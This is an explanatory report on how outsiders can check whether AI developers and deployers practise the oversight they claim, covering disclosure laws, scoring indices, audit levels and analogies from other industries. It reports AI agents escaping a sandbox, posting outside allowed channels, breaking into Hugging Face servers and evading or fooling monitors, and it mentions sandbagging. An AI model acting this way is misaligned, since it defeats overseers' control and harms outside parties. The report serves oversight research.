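# How outsiders can check whether AI organizations practise the oversight they claim

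## What AI organizations claim about their oversight, and why outsiders check

Organizations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) generally say publicly that they supervise it. They publish policies, risk reports and safety test results, which customers, lawmakers and ordinary users rely on when deciding how far to trust a system. Outsiders can seldom see whether the supervision takes place as described, and the organizations have reasons to describe it favourably. Regulators of factories, hospitals and banks have long faced the same difficulty. For AI, people still disagree about who should do the checking and what the checkers need to see.

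*Oversight* is what an organization does to supervise its AI systems: monitoring them, having people review important decisions, testing for danger, and acting on the results. A *developer* builds AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work or offers one to the public. Hospitals and insurers can be deployers, and developers often are too, since they use their own models internally. A *safety framework* is a developer's published statement of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. An *auditor* is a private outside body that checks an organization's claims or practices against a standard. An *inspector* is a public official with legal power to enter premises, demand information or run tests.

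*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification by outsiders, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures how a system or an organization performs. The results can differ, because a company may describe weak safeguards accurately or claim excellent safeguards that were never switched on. Checking claimed oversight is mostly verification.

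### Four questions about a safeguard

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods had posted results to a public site, although staff had told it to post them only to the company's Slack workspace. The model had first spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff could spot failures like this because they had limited the model's use and were monitoring it. They paused access, built a monitor that follows the whole run of a model's actions and can halt a session, and then restored limited access. OpenAI thus claims that it monitors its internal AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, running commands and using other software) and acts on the alerts. It later added that a similar system monitors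 all outside use in which its GPT-6 Astra model operates tools.

Deployers more often claim that a person reviews each adverse decision. For example, an insurer might say that a doctor looks at the file before it refuses to pay, or an agency might say that an official does so before it stops a benefit.

Either claim bundles together four questions, and they call for different evidence.

| Question | Evidence about monitored AI agents | Evidence about human review |
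|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard exist? | The monitoring software and a written procedure for alerts | A rule that requires review, and staff whose job it is |
| Does it run every day? | The share of agent activity that the monitor covered | The time reviewers spent on each case, and whether they opened the file |
| Does it catch what it should? | The share of known bad actions that set off an alert | The share of wrong decisions that reviewers noticed |
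| Does anyone act on what it catches? | What staff did after each alert, and how soon | How often a reviewer's objection changed the decision |

An outsider can often find out whether a safeguard exists by reading a document, but checking how it works in practice requires operating records. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) similarly sort the information an auditor might want into three groups, starting with policies and organization charts, then internal reports and control designs, and finally incident records, staff interviews and logs. They found that outside checks of AI companies mostly cover narrow technical questions, such as whether a model has a dangerous ability, with little evidence of checks on whether a company follows its own safety framework.

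Events at two developers in 2026 show how a safeguard can exist on paper but fail in practice. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen exchanges with its models and block help with biological weapons. It first released models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers then did not run for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers would not have received any flagged exchanges.

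When Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, the gap was still open, and Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since corrected the rating it gave then from "very low" to "low". It searched the old exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world danger. It also concluded that other, similar gaps had become more likely. Nobody needed to lie for outsiders to be misled. A reader in February who completely trusted Anthropic's honesty would still have come away with a false belief about what was running.

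The evidence is mixed on whether monitors catch what they should. METR, a nonprofit, had access to internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that monitoring systems in use have caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they vary in quality and can be disabled or fooled. Monitoring may be getting harder, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor. Much also depends on which activities a company monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains how the company's models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests without anyone noticing at the time. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but for test runs it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found the incidents after a disclosure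 by OpenAI prompted it to go back and look.

Even a safeguard that detects a real problem depends on staff to act on its warning, as OpenAI's case shows. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. Another internal team had seen an agent using the same message board a month earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Anthropic has admitted to a milder version of the same failure, in which its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

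On 19 July, agents in an OpenAI testing environment took control of a machine there and began to move into the company's internal systems, as Axios later reported from OpenAI's technical report. The next day, OpenAI published its account of successful monitoring and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to the long-running model. Both statements may be true, because the first concerns cybersecurity tests and the second concerns staff use of a particular model. But readers could not have learned of the June alert from the July account.

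### The 1.2-second review

The deployer's claim has also failed in a well-documented case, though the system involved was not AI in the present sense. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the rejections, but according to internal records, they rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

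Cigna drew up a list of which tests and treatments it would pay for with which illnesses, and called it PXDX, for procedure-to-diagnosis. A computer checked each claim against the list and picked out the mismatches, a simple lookup that required no machine learning. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

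One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test, which Cigna called medically unnecessary although the test had confirmed a deficiency. The patient, a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because the records showed no earlier deficiency. The patient won only when an independent reviewer ruled for him, seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX rejection, so appeals could reveal only a small share of any errors.

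Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not deny anyone care. It declined to answer further questions. A former executive said the company's lawyers had approved the idea. Two members of Cigna plans later sued. According to The Hospitalist, their complaint describes PXDX as an algorithm that replaces the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that California requires. The head of a congressional committee also wrote to the company. According to ProPublica, she cited a reversal rate of about 80% for denials in a different Cigna process, in which procedures are approved in advance, and suggested that if PXDX rejections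 were similar, patients were paying bills their insurance should have covered.

An auditor who checked only Cigna's paperwork would have found a reviewer, a procedure and a signature. The decisive evidence was an internal spreadsheet that Cigna used to track how fast each doctor cleared cases, and reporters made it public. A deployer that has AI propose decisions and a person approve them has much the same set-up, and it also saves money when the person hurries. One insurer's case can't establish how common such reviews are, but Cigna had used its system for more than a decade, which shows that a company can formally meet a requirement for human review for years while almost no reviewing takes place.

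### Why the organization's word is not enough

An incentive problem underlies these cases. The organization knows far more about its safeguards than any outsider does, and it benefits if outsiders think well of them. Brundage and colleagues describe how commercial deadlines put pressure on a developer's safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also describe a market in which careful developers spend more on safety, careless ones can make similar claims while spending less, and customers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay more for the careful developers' products.

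Even outsiders with some standing to ask questions know much less than the AI organizations do. After Anthropic's test incidents, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company whether anyone there or at the testing firm Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. According to a follow-up letter from his office, Anthropic's response did not address the question. Casar had no way to look up the answer himself, even though it was close to a yes-or-no question.

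Companies do publish things that embarrass them, and nearly everything above about Anthropic and OpenAI comes from their own disclosures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to reveal. But his view presumes that the company is not silently leaving out the worst, which nobody can test by reading the report. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of Anthropic's report, had not done so. Relying on candour can also mislead, because a developer that looks for its own failures and publishes them will seem less safe than one that does neither. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards.

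Brundage and colleagues write that third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they would need to assess the risk. Most proposals for checking AI organizations try to ensure that the same people have both independence and access.

### Borrowing evidence from other industries

How outsiders can best check these claims is partly an empirical question, but there are almost no experiments on inspecting AI organizations. Too few companies build the most capable models for researchers to send surprise visitors to half of them, scheduled visitors to the rest, and compare the results. Factories, nursing homes, hospitals and restaurants number in the thousands, so researchers have been able to run field experiments there, randomly assigning different kinds of checking to different sites. They have also studied natural experiments, in which a change in rules or timing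 determined which sites got which kind of checking.

Results from factory or kitchen inspections apply to AI only as far as the situations match. The incentives are similar, since a polluter also knows more than its inspector and profits from a clean report. It also matters whether staff can adopt the safe practice for the check and drop it afterwards, as a cook can by scrubbing a kitchen for one morning. Some AI safeguards are just as easy to switch on and off, as the single setting at Anthropic showed. Others are built into a model through training, and checking those without warning would add little.

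The comparison is weaker when it comes to measuring the truth. Researchers can put an instrument in a factory's chimney to run a *backcheck*, a second, independent measurement that tests whether the first checker reported truthfully. No instrument records whether an engineer took an alert seriously, and the nearest substitute is a log that the company itself keeps. AI systems also change faster than boilers do, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. People also behave differently when a business can lose its licence for failing an inspection than when there is no penalty, so a result from a strict regime may not hold under a voluntary one. Findings about how checkers respond to whoever pays them therefore probably apply better to AI than findings about how often to inspect.

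### Four views and what divides them

People who agree that outsiders should check AI organizations disagree about how. Some think published reports are enough if the law requires them and punishes false ones. Others think a report is worth little until independent auditors with access to inside information have compared it with the company's records. Supporters of government inspection argue that only officials with legal powers can make a company show what it would rather not. Others want outsiders to test AI systems without asking permission, posing as ordinary users, because an organization cannot prepare for a check it does not know about.

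Much of the disagreement is about facts. If auditors go easy on clients who choose and pay them, inside access is less useful than its supporters hope. If a company is allowed to cut passages from an evaluator's report before publication, the public may never learn what the evaluator saw. Staff who can guess the date of an inspection can tidy up for it, though people dispute how much difference this makes. Outsiders can test the product that customers use, but the OpenAI agents did their damage from inside the company's testing environment, where no customer could have watched them. All four approaches also face *gaming*, which means changing what checkers see without changing ordinary practice, and people disagree about how often checkers can catch it.

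## The view that published reports backed by law are enough

People who favour published reports would let a developer supervise itself, as long as the law punishes false reports. The laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly follow this approach.

Supporters can start from the fact that a company's own engineers know its systems best, without assuming that companies are unusually honest. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments that "can complement – but do not replace – internal safety processes", because internal teams have deep knowledge of what they have built. It adds that few outside organizations can yet do such work rigorously and securely, and that the field has no technical standards for making their results comparable.

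Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's permission. A detailed description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. The Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need. It accepts some outside assessment, and its members hire assessors, but it leaves the developer to decide when they come and how much they see.

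The rest of the case depends on the law. Exaggerating in a blog post is much less risky for a company than exaggerating in a document that a statute requires, when the statute punishes false statements. A company that exaggerates must also count on every employee who knows the truth to keep quiet. Because the technology changes quickly, supporters would rather let companies write their own safety frameworks than have legislators set the tests in advance. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended California's law for roughly this reason.

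### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

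New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has added a requirement for independent audits.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, before they release a model, a report on its risks. They must also submit an initial report on any serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The public sees less, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to manage the risks.

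| Duty | What an outsider can check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists, what it promises and how it has changed | Whether staff follow it |
| Publish a risk summary with each new model | Whether it appeared on time and which tests it lists | Whether staff ran the tests as described, and what the summary leaves out |
| Report serious incidents to officials | Very little, unless news of an incident gets out some other way | Whether the developer looked for incidents and reported all that it found |
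| Send officials summaries of internal risks | Nothing, because the summaries are not public | Everything in them |

California's ban on false statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible, since companies would publish much less if every honest mistake were illegal. But it makes liability a poor protection against errors like the one in Anthropic's February risk report, because a company that does not know about a failure has a good defence.

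Incident reports also depend on what the developer has noticed. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that seldom reviews its test runs will have little to report. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without either. A break-in that physically hurt nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, may not qualify. The state will publish only anonymized totals of the reports it receives, once a year from 2027.

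### Scoring companies from their own documents

Several groups have tried to score companies on what they publish. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as safety testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

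A company that scores zero may still protect its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing proof, and it has an obvious reason to keep quiet about its security. Some of the companies also build few models of their own. A point means only that a company published a convincing enough description, so the company may not be doing what it described.

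In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies' disclosure on 100 indicators, ranging from training data and computing power to how people use the finished models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed many of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports for the project did considerably better, so part of the score reflects effort put into paperwork. Most companies published plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests.

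The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, measures more than disclosure. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including some independent tests of their models and records of harmful incidents. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators and gave it to seven outside reviewers, who graded each company in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. But the reviewers relied mainly on public documents, and on a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered, to judge what happens inside the companies. Two of the indicators, which give credit for engaging with the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, have little to do with whether a safeguard is running.

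DeepSeek landed in the middle group for transparency but failed the safety index, so the choice of indicators matters. But no choice of indicators would let a scorer tell from published documents whether safeguards work in practice. In February 2026 a scorer would have credited Anthropic for its biological-weapons filters without knowing about the gap on its contractor platforms. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a similar limit in reviews of a developer's safety reasoning, since documentation describes intended designs and gives limited insight into how they work in operation.

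### Disputes over developers' own rules

A published framework does let outsiders spot apparent breaches. The Midas Project, a campaign group, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes about the group's findings and describes four disputes from 2025 and 2026.

The simplest case concerns xAI. In August 2025 the company published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more dangerous when the model can act on its own.

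OpenAI's case concerned the wording of its framework. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

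Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further evaluations had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had been running that model all along. Outsiders could compare the scores with Google's promise, but their only evidence of the further evaluations was the spokesperson's statement.

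Anthropic's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that legal force will make frameworks reliable. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it removed the voluntary policy's central promise, which was to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

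Karnofsky's explanation points to a problem with letting a company judge itself against strict rules. The more a bad result would hurt the company, the more it wants to find a good one. Looser rules reduce that pressure but leave less to enforce. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify changes to its framework but does not stop it from weakening it. A law that holds companies to their own written commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less.

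Still, publishing the frameworks did some good here. Without them, critics would have had nothing to compare the companies' conduct with, and the companies would have had no need to explain themselves. But no one had the authority to settle the argument before the model came out.

### How self-reports have fared elsewhere

Mandatory self-reports are easier to check for accuracy in fields where someone later found a better measurement. Chinese cities used to send their air pollution figures to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which had come to include cleaner air. In the early 2010s the government began receiving readings from the cities' monitoring stations in real time, which made it much harder to leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number.

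Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings of PM10, particles no more than ten micrometres across, just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. The measuring instruments stayed the same, so a sudden jump on the day of the switch would suggest a change in reporting rather than in the air. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35% of the average level afterwards, and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found that it held under different ways of accounting for the weather.

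Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually and found statistically significant underreporting in 33 of them, fewer than half. It tended to be worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. A reader of the old figures would have had trouble telling the honest cities from the others, and someone comparing AI companies' reports today has the same problem.

Self-reports can also mislead without containing a false number. In the United States, state and local governments run many of the monitors used to check whether they meet federal air standards. Each monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in a three-month period, and federal regulators ignore the missing days. In September 2013 a monitor in Jersey City stopped for 13 days, just as lane closures near the George Washington Bridge were causing traffic jams. The US Environmental Protection Agency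 blamed an equipment malfunction.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, asked whether monitors tended to stop when the authorities expected dirty air, using public pollution alerts as evidence of that expectation. The Jersey City monitor normally produced a reading on 88% of scheduled days. Around the day of an alert, that rate fell by about 28 percentage points, or roughly a third. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers assigned the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only about 1.4% of these trials produced a change as extreme as the real one over the week around an alert.

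They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and found clusters of monitors with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already violating federal standards. EPA officials suggested that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a period of high pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that, if so, the maintenance had made the monitors miss the peaks. Their statistics cannot establish what any particular official intended, but the missing days made the air look cleaner.

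AI developers can have the same sort of gap, as Anthropic did while its filters and their logging were off. A ban on false statements would do little about this. A rule requiring companies to report what share of activity each monitor covered, including periods when it was not running, would help more.

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, used to rate nursing homes' staffing from the homes' own unverified reports, which covered the two weeks before an inspection. In April 2018 it switched to a better record that homes already had, their daily payroll. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* compared the two methods for more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower staffing under the new one, with an average drop of 12%. Researchers from Harvard and Vanderbilt studied 15,399 homes and also found that 70% had reported more staff than their payroll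 records showed. The gap was widest at for-profit homes, according to *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* in McKnight's.

Part of that gap may have an innocent explanation. Medicare warned that the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently, and an industry representative compared them to Fahrenheit and Celsius. Payroll data can also miss overtime by salaried staff, although four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour. Some homes may have truthfully reported the extra staff they brought in around an inspection.

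Spending records also give reason to suspect that nursing homes inflated their reported staffing. A home with more nurses should spend more on them, but after Medicare introduced its star ratings, reported staffing of licensed practical nurses followed spending less closely than before. A California study described by Brookings suggests that outright inflation may be fairly rare. It estimated that 6% to 12% of homes were probably inflating their self-reported ratings, which had no association with what inspectors found on site.

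The local officials and nursing homes had legal duties to report and something to gain from looking good, and their figures were wrong often enough to mislead the people who relied on them. These cases do not prove that AI developers distort their reports. Accuracy improved in China and in the nursing homes when the authorities began to collect records that the reporting body could not easily alter first. For an AI developer, comparable records might be logs of what a monitor screened and what staff did after each alert.

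### Employees as a check

Employees can already see those records, so the case for self-reporting depends heavily on their willingness to speak. SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The law offers no such protection for going to the press, which is how the public learned of Cigna's 1.2-second reviews.

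Written protections can also be weaker than they look. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably good, but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticize a company. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developer Z.ai.

In 2026, several safety staff left their employers and openly criticized them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, speaking for himself, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

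By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left as well and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). Few people could have known more about how the company's reports compared with its practice, so Robinson's departure deserves weight. But outsiders cannot test either his claim or the company's without seeing particular decisions and the records behind them.

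Silence from the remaining staff is hard to interpret too, because they may be satisfied or afraid for their jobs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading developers. If many do, the companies will have fewer people who would notice a misleading report and be willing to expose it.

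## The view that independent auditors need inside access

Outsiders can't count on a developer's employees to reveal what is in its records, so supporters of auditing want some outsiders to see the records directly. Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed version of the idea in January 2026. They concede that developers are right to keep some facts secret. Companies already withhold, for instance, details that could help someone use a model to make a biological weapon. Much of the rest would mean little to readers without technical training. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent experts to examine the confidential material and publish conclusions, much as accountants do with a company's books.

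Supporters of inside access also expect public information to become less useful. A developer may use its most dangerous systems only inside the company, where customers cannot test them. A model may also become capable of deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and someone who sees only its answers would struggle to notice.

Current practice is far from this. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that any user has. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their employers could benefit if demand for audits grew. But the authors make fairly modest claims about what an audit can prove.

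### Why they would audit the whole company

An audit's findings can be accurate for one model but not for the developer as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A developer runs many systems besides its best-known product, such as research models, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working in an OpenAI testing environment, so an audit of ChatGPT would not have covered them.

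The same model can be safer in one place than in another, because its safety depends heavily on settings such as which tools it can use and how strict its filters are. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and an auditor who tested only the public service would have had no reason to suspect it.

A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many actions over a long period. If a company protects its public service well but its model's weights badly, a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor approved.

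For these reasons the auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of computing power can reveal a large undisclosed training run, or show that the company has lost track of its own work. Examining governance includes learning who makes safety decisions, who writes the documents and what pressures they are under, which helps an auditor judge how far to trust the documents.

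### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor sees and what they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

An AAL-1 audit lasts a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor tests several versions of it from the outside, can switch off its filters, and can read the model's written reasoning. The company also supplies some internal documents, an organization chart and interviews with key staff. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, including its account of how it trained the model. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-1 audit is weak evidence about oversight in practice because, according to Brundage and colleagues, it can reveal glaring gaps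 between a company's policies and its documentation, but not gaps between the documentation and what staff actually do.

An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. Auditors get partial access to the inner workings of the main systems, along with samples of training and testing logs and records of past incidents and safety decisions. They interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described, and check that the model they are examining is the one customers use. They could then report, for example, that they had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure for a particular model. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

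At AAL-3, several auditors work with the company for years. They have full access to its models, can examine any system or decision, and watch training runs and releases as they happen. They might conclude that they can see every major training run and that none above an agreed size has gone undisclosed. This level should catch most concealment, provided that the auditors' monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expected the company to exploit every chance to cheat would still not rely on this level when the stakes were very high.

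Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception by the company. It borrows from arms control verification and assumes a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat. Separate teams, with no shared weakness that could compromise them all, would use logs that reveal tampering, take apart samples of hardware and carry out unannounced inspections. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. The auditors could then confirm compliance with an agreed restriction even if the company had tried to evade it, although a completely new method of evasion might still defeat them.

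Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. They guessed that, if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They want all frontier AI to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. Their highly uncertain estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and possibly several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

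For now, auditors have to assume that the company is not lying to them. This limits what they can promise, but it doesn't make their work useless. Anthropic's risk report in February was wrong because the company overlooked something, and an honest company that has misunderstood its own systems has good reason to want someone to check.

### What an auditor could say about monitored agents

The four levels would support quite different conclusions about a developer's claim that it monitors its internal AI agents and acts on the alerts.

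| Level | What the auditor could report | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company has a monitor and a written procedure for alerts, and key staff describe both in the same way | The monitor may be off in places, or staff may ignore it |
| AAL-2 | The monitor was running in the logs the auditor sampled, and staff followed the procedure for the alerts the auditor checked | Agents may run unmonitored somewhere the auditor did not sample |
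| AAL-3 | The monitor covers all agent activity the auditor can see, and the auditor learns of gaps and ignored alerts as they occur | Someone may have compromised the auditor's own monitoring |
| AAL-4 | No significant agent activity takes place outside the monitored systems, even if the company has tried to hide some | The company may have used a method of evasion that nobody anticipated |

An AAL-2 auditor at OpenAI who asked for recent alerts and the decisions that followed would have had a fair chance of finding the 27 June alert and the decision not to stop the test. This assumes the audit covered cybersecurity tests as well as staff use of the company's models.

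Anthropic's filter gap would have been harder to find. The company had not thought of its contractor platforms as a source of risk, so it might well have left them off any list it gave an auditor. The auditor would have needed a complete list of where Anthropic's models ran, to compare with where the filters were producing logs. This kind of completeness separates AAL-3 from AAL-2, and Brundage and colleagues regard it as one of the main unsolved technical problems.

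### A narrower review

An outsider could also check only whether the company follows its own safety framework, without assessing how dangerous its models are. Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), argue that such reviews would make companies more likely to comply and would reassure people inside and outside them. They discuss who could do the review, what the reviewer could consult, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, when to review and how the findings should affect the company's decisions. For each question they offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option.

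A reviewer would examine much the same evidence as in the organizational part of an AAL-2 audit: release checklists, records of concerns staff had raised with managers, and records of the decisions that followed. The reviewer would also interview safety, security, policy and product staff to check whether those decisions were made as documented. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think, for example, a reviewer could have asked for the further evaluations that the spokesperson mentioned and checked whether they were dated before the launch. In OpenAI's case, earlier drafts of its framework might have shown whether the company had always meant the safeguards to apply only to models that work alone for long periods.

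Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews can create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation. They think practices from other industries can partly solve these problems. Removing the risk to reputation entirely would make reviews much less useful, because they could not report anything embarrassing. But if reviews are voluntary, only the companies that agree to one run that risk.

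Such a review is also only as demanding as the framework it checks against. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, so a reviewer checking the current policy could not report a broken promise if the company continued development.

### How audits are entering law and policy

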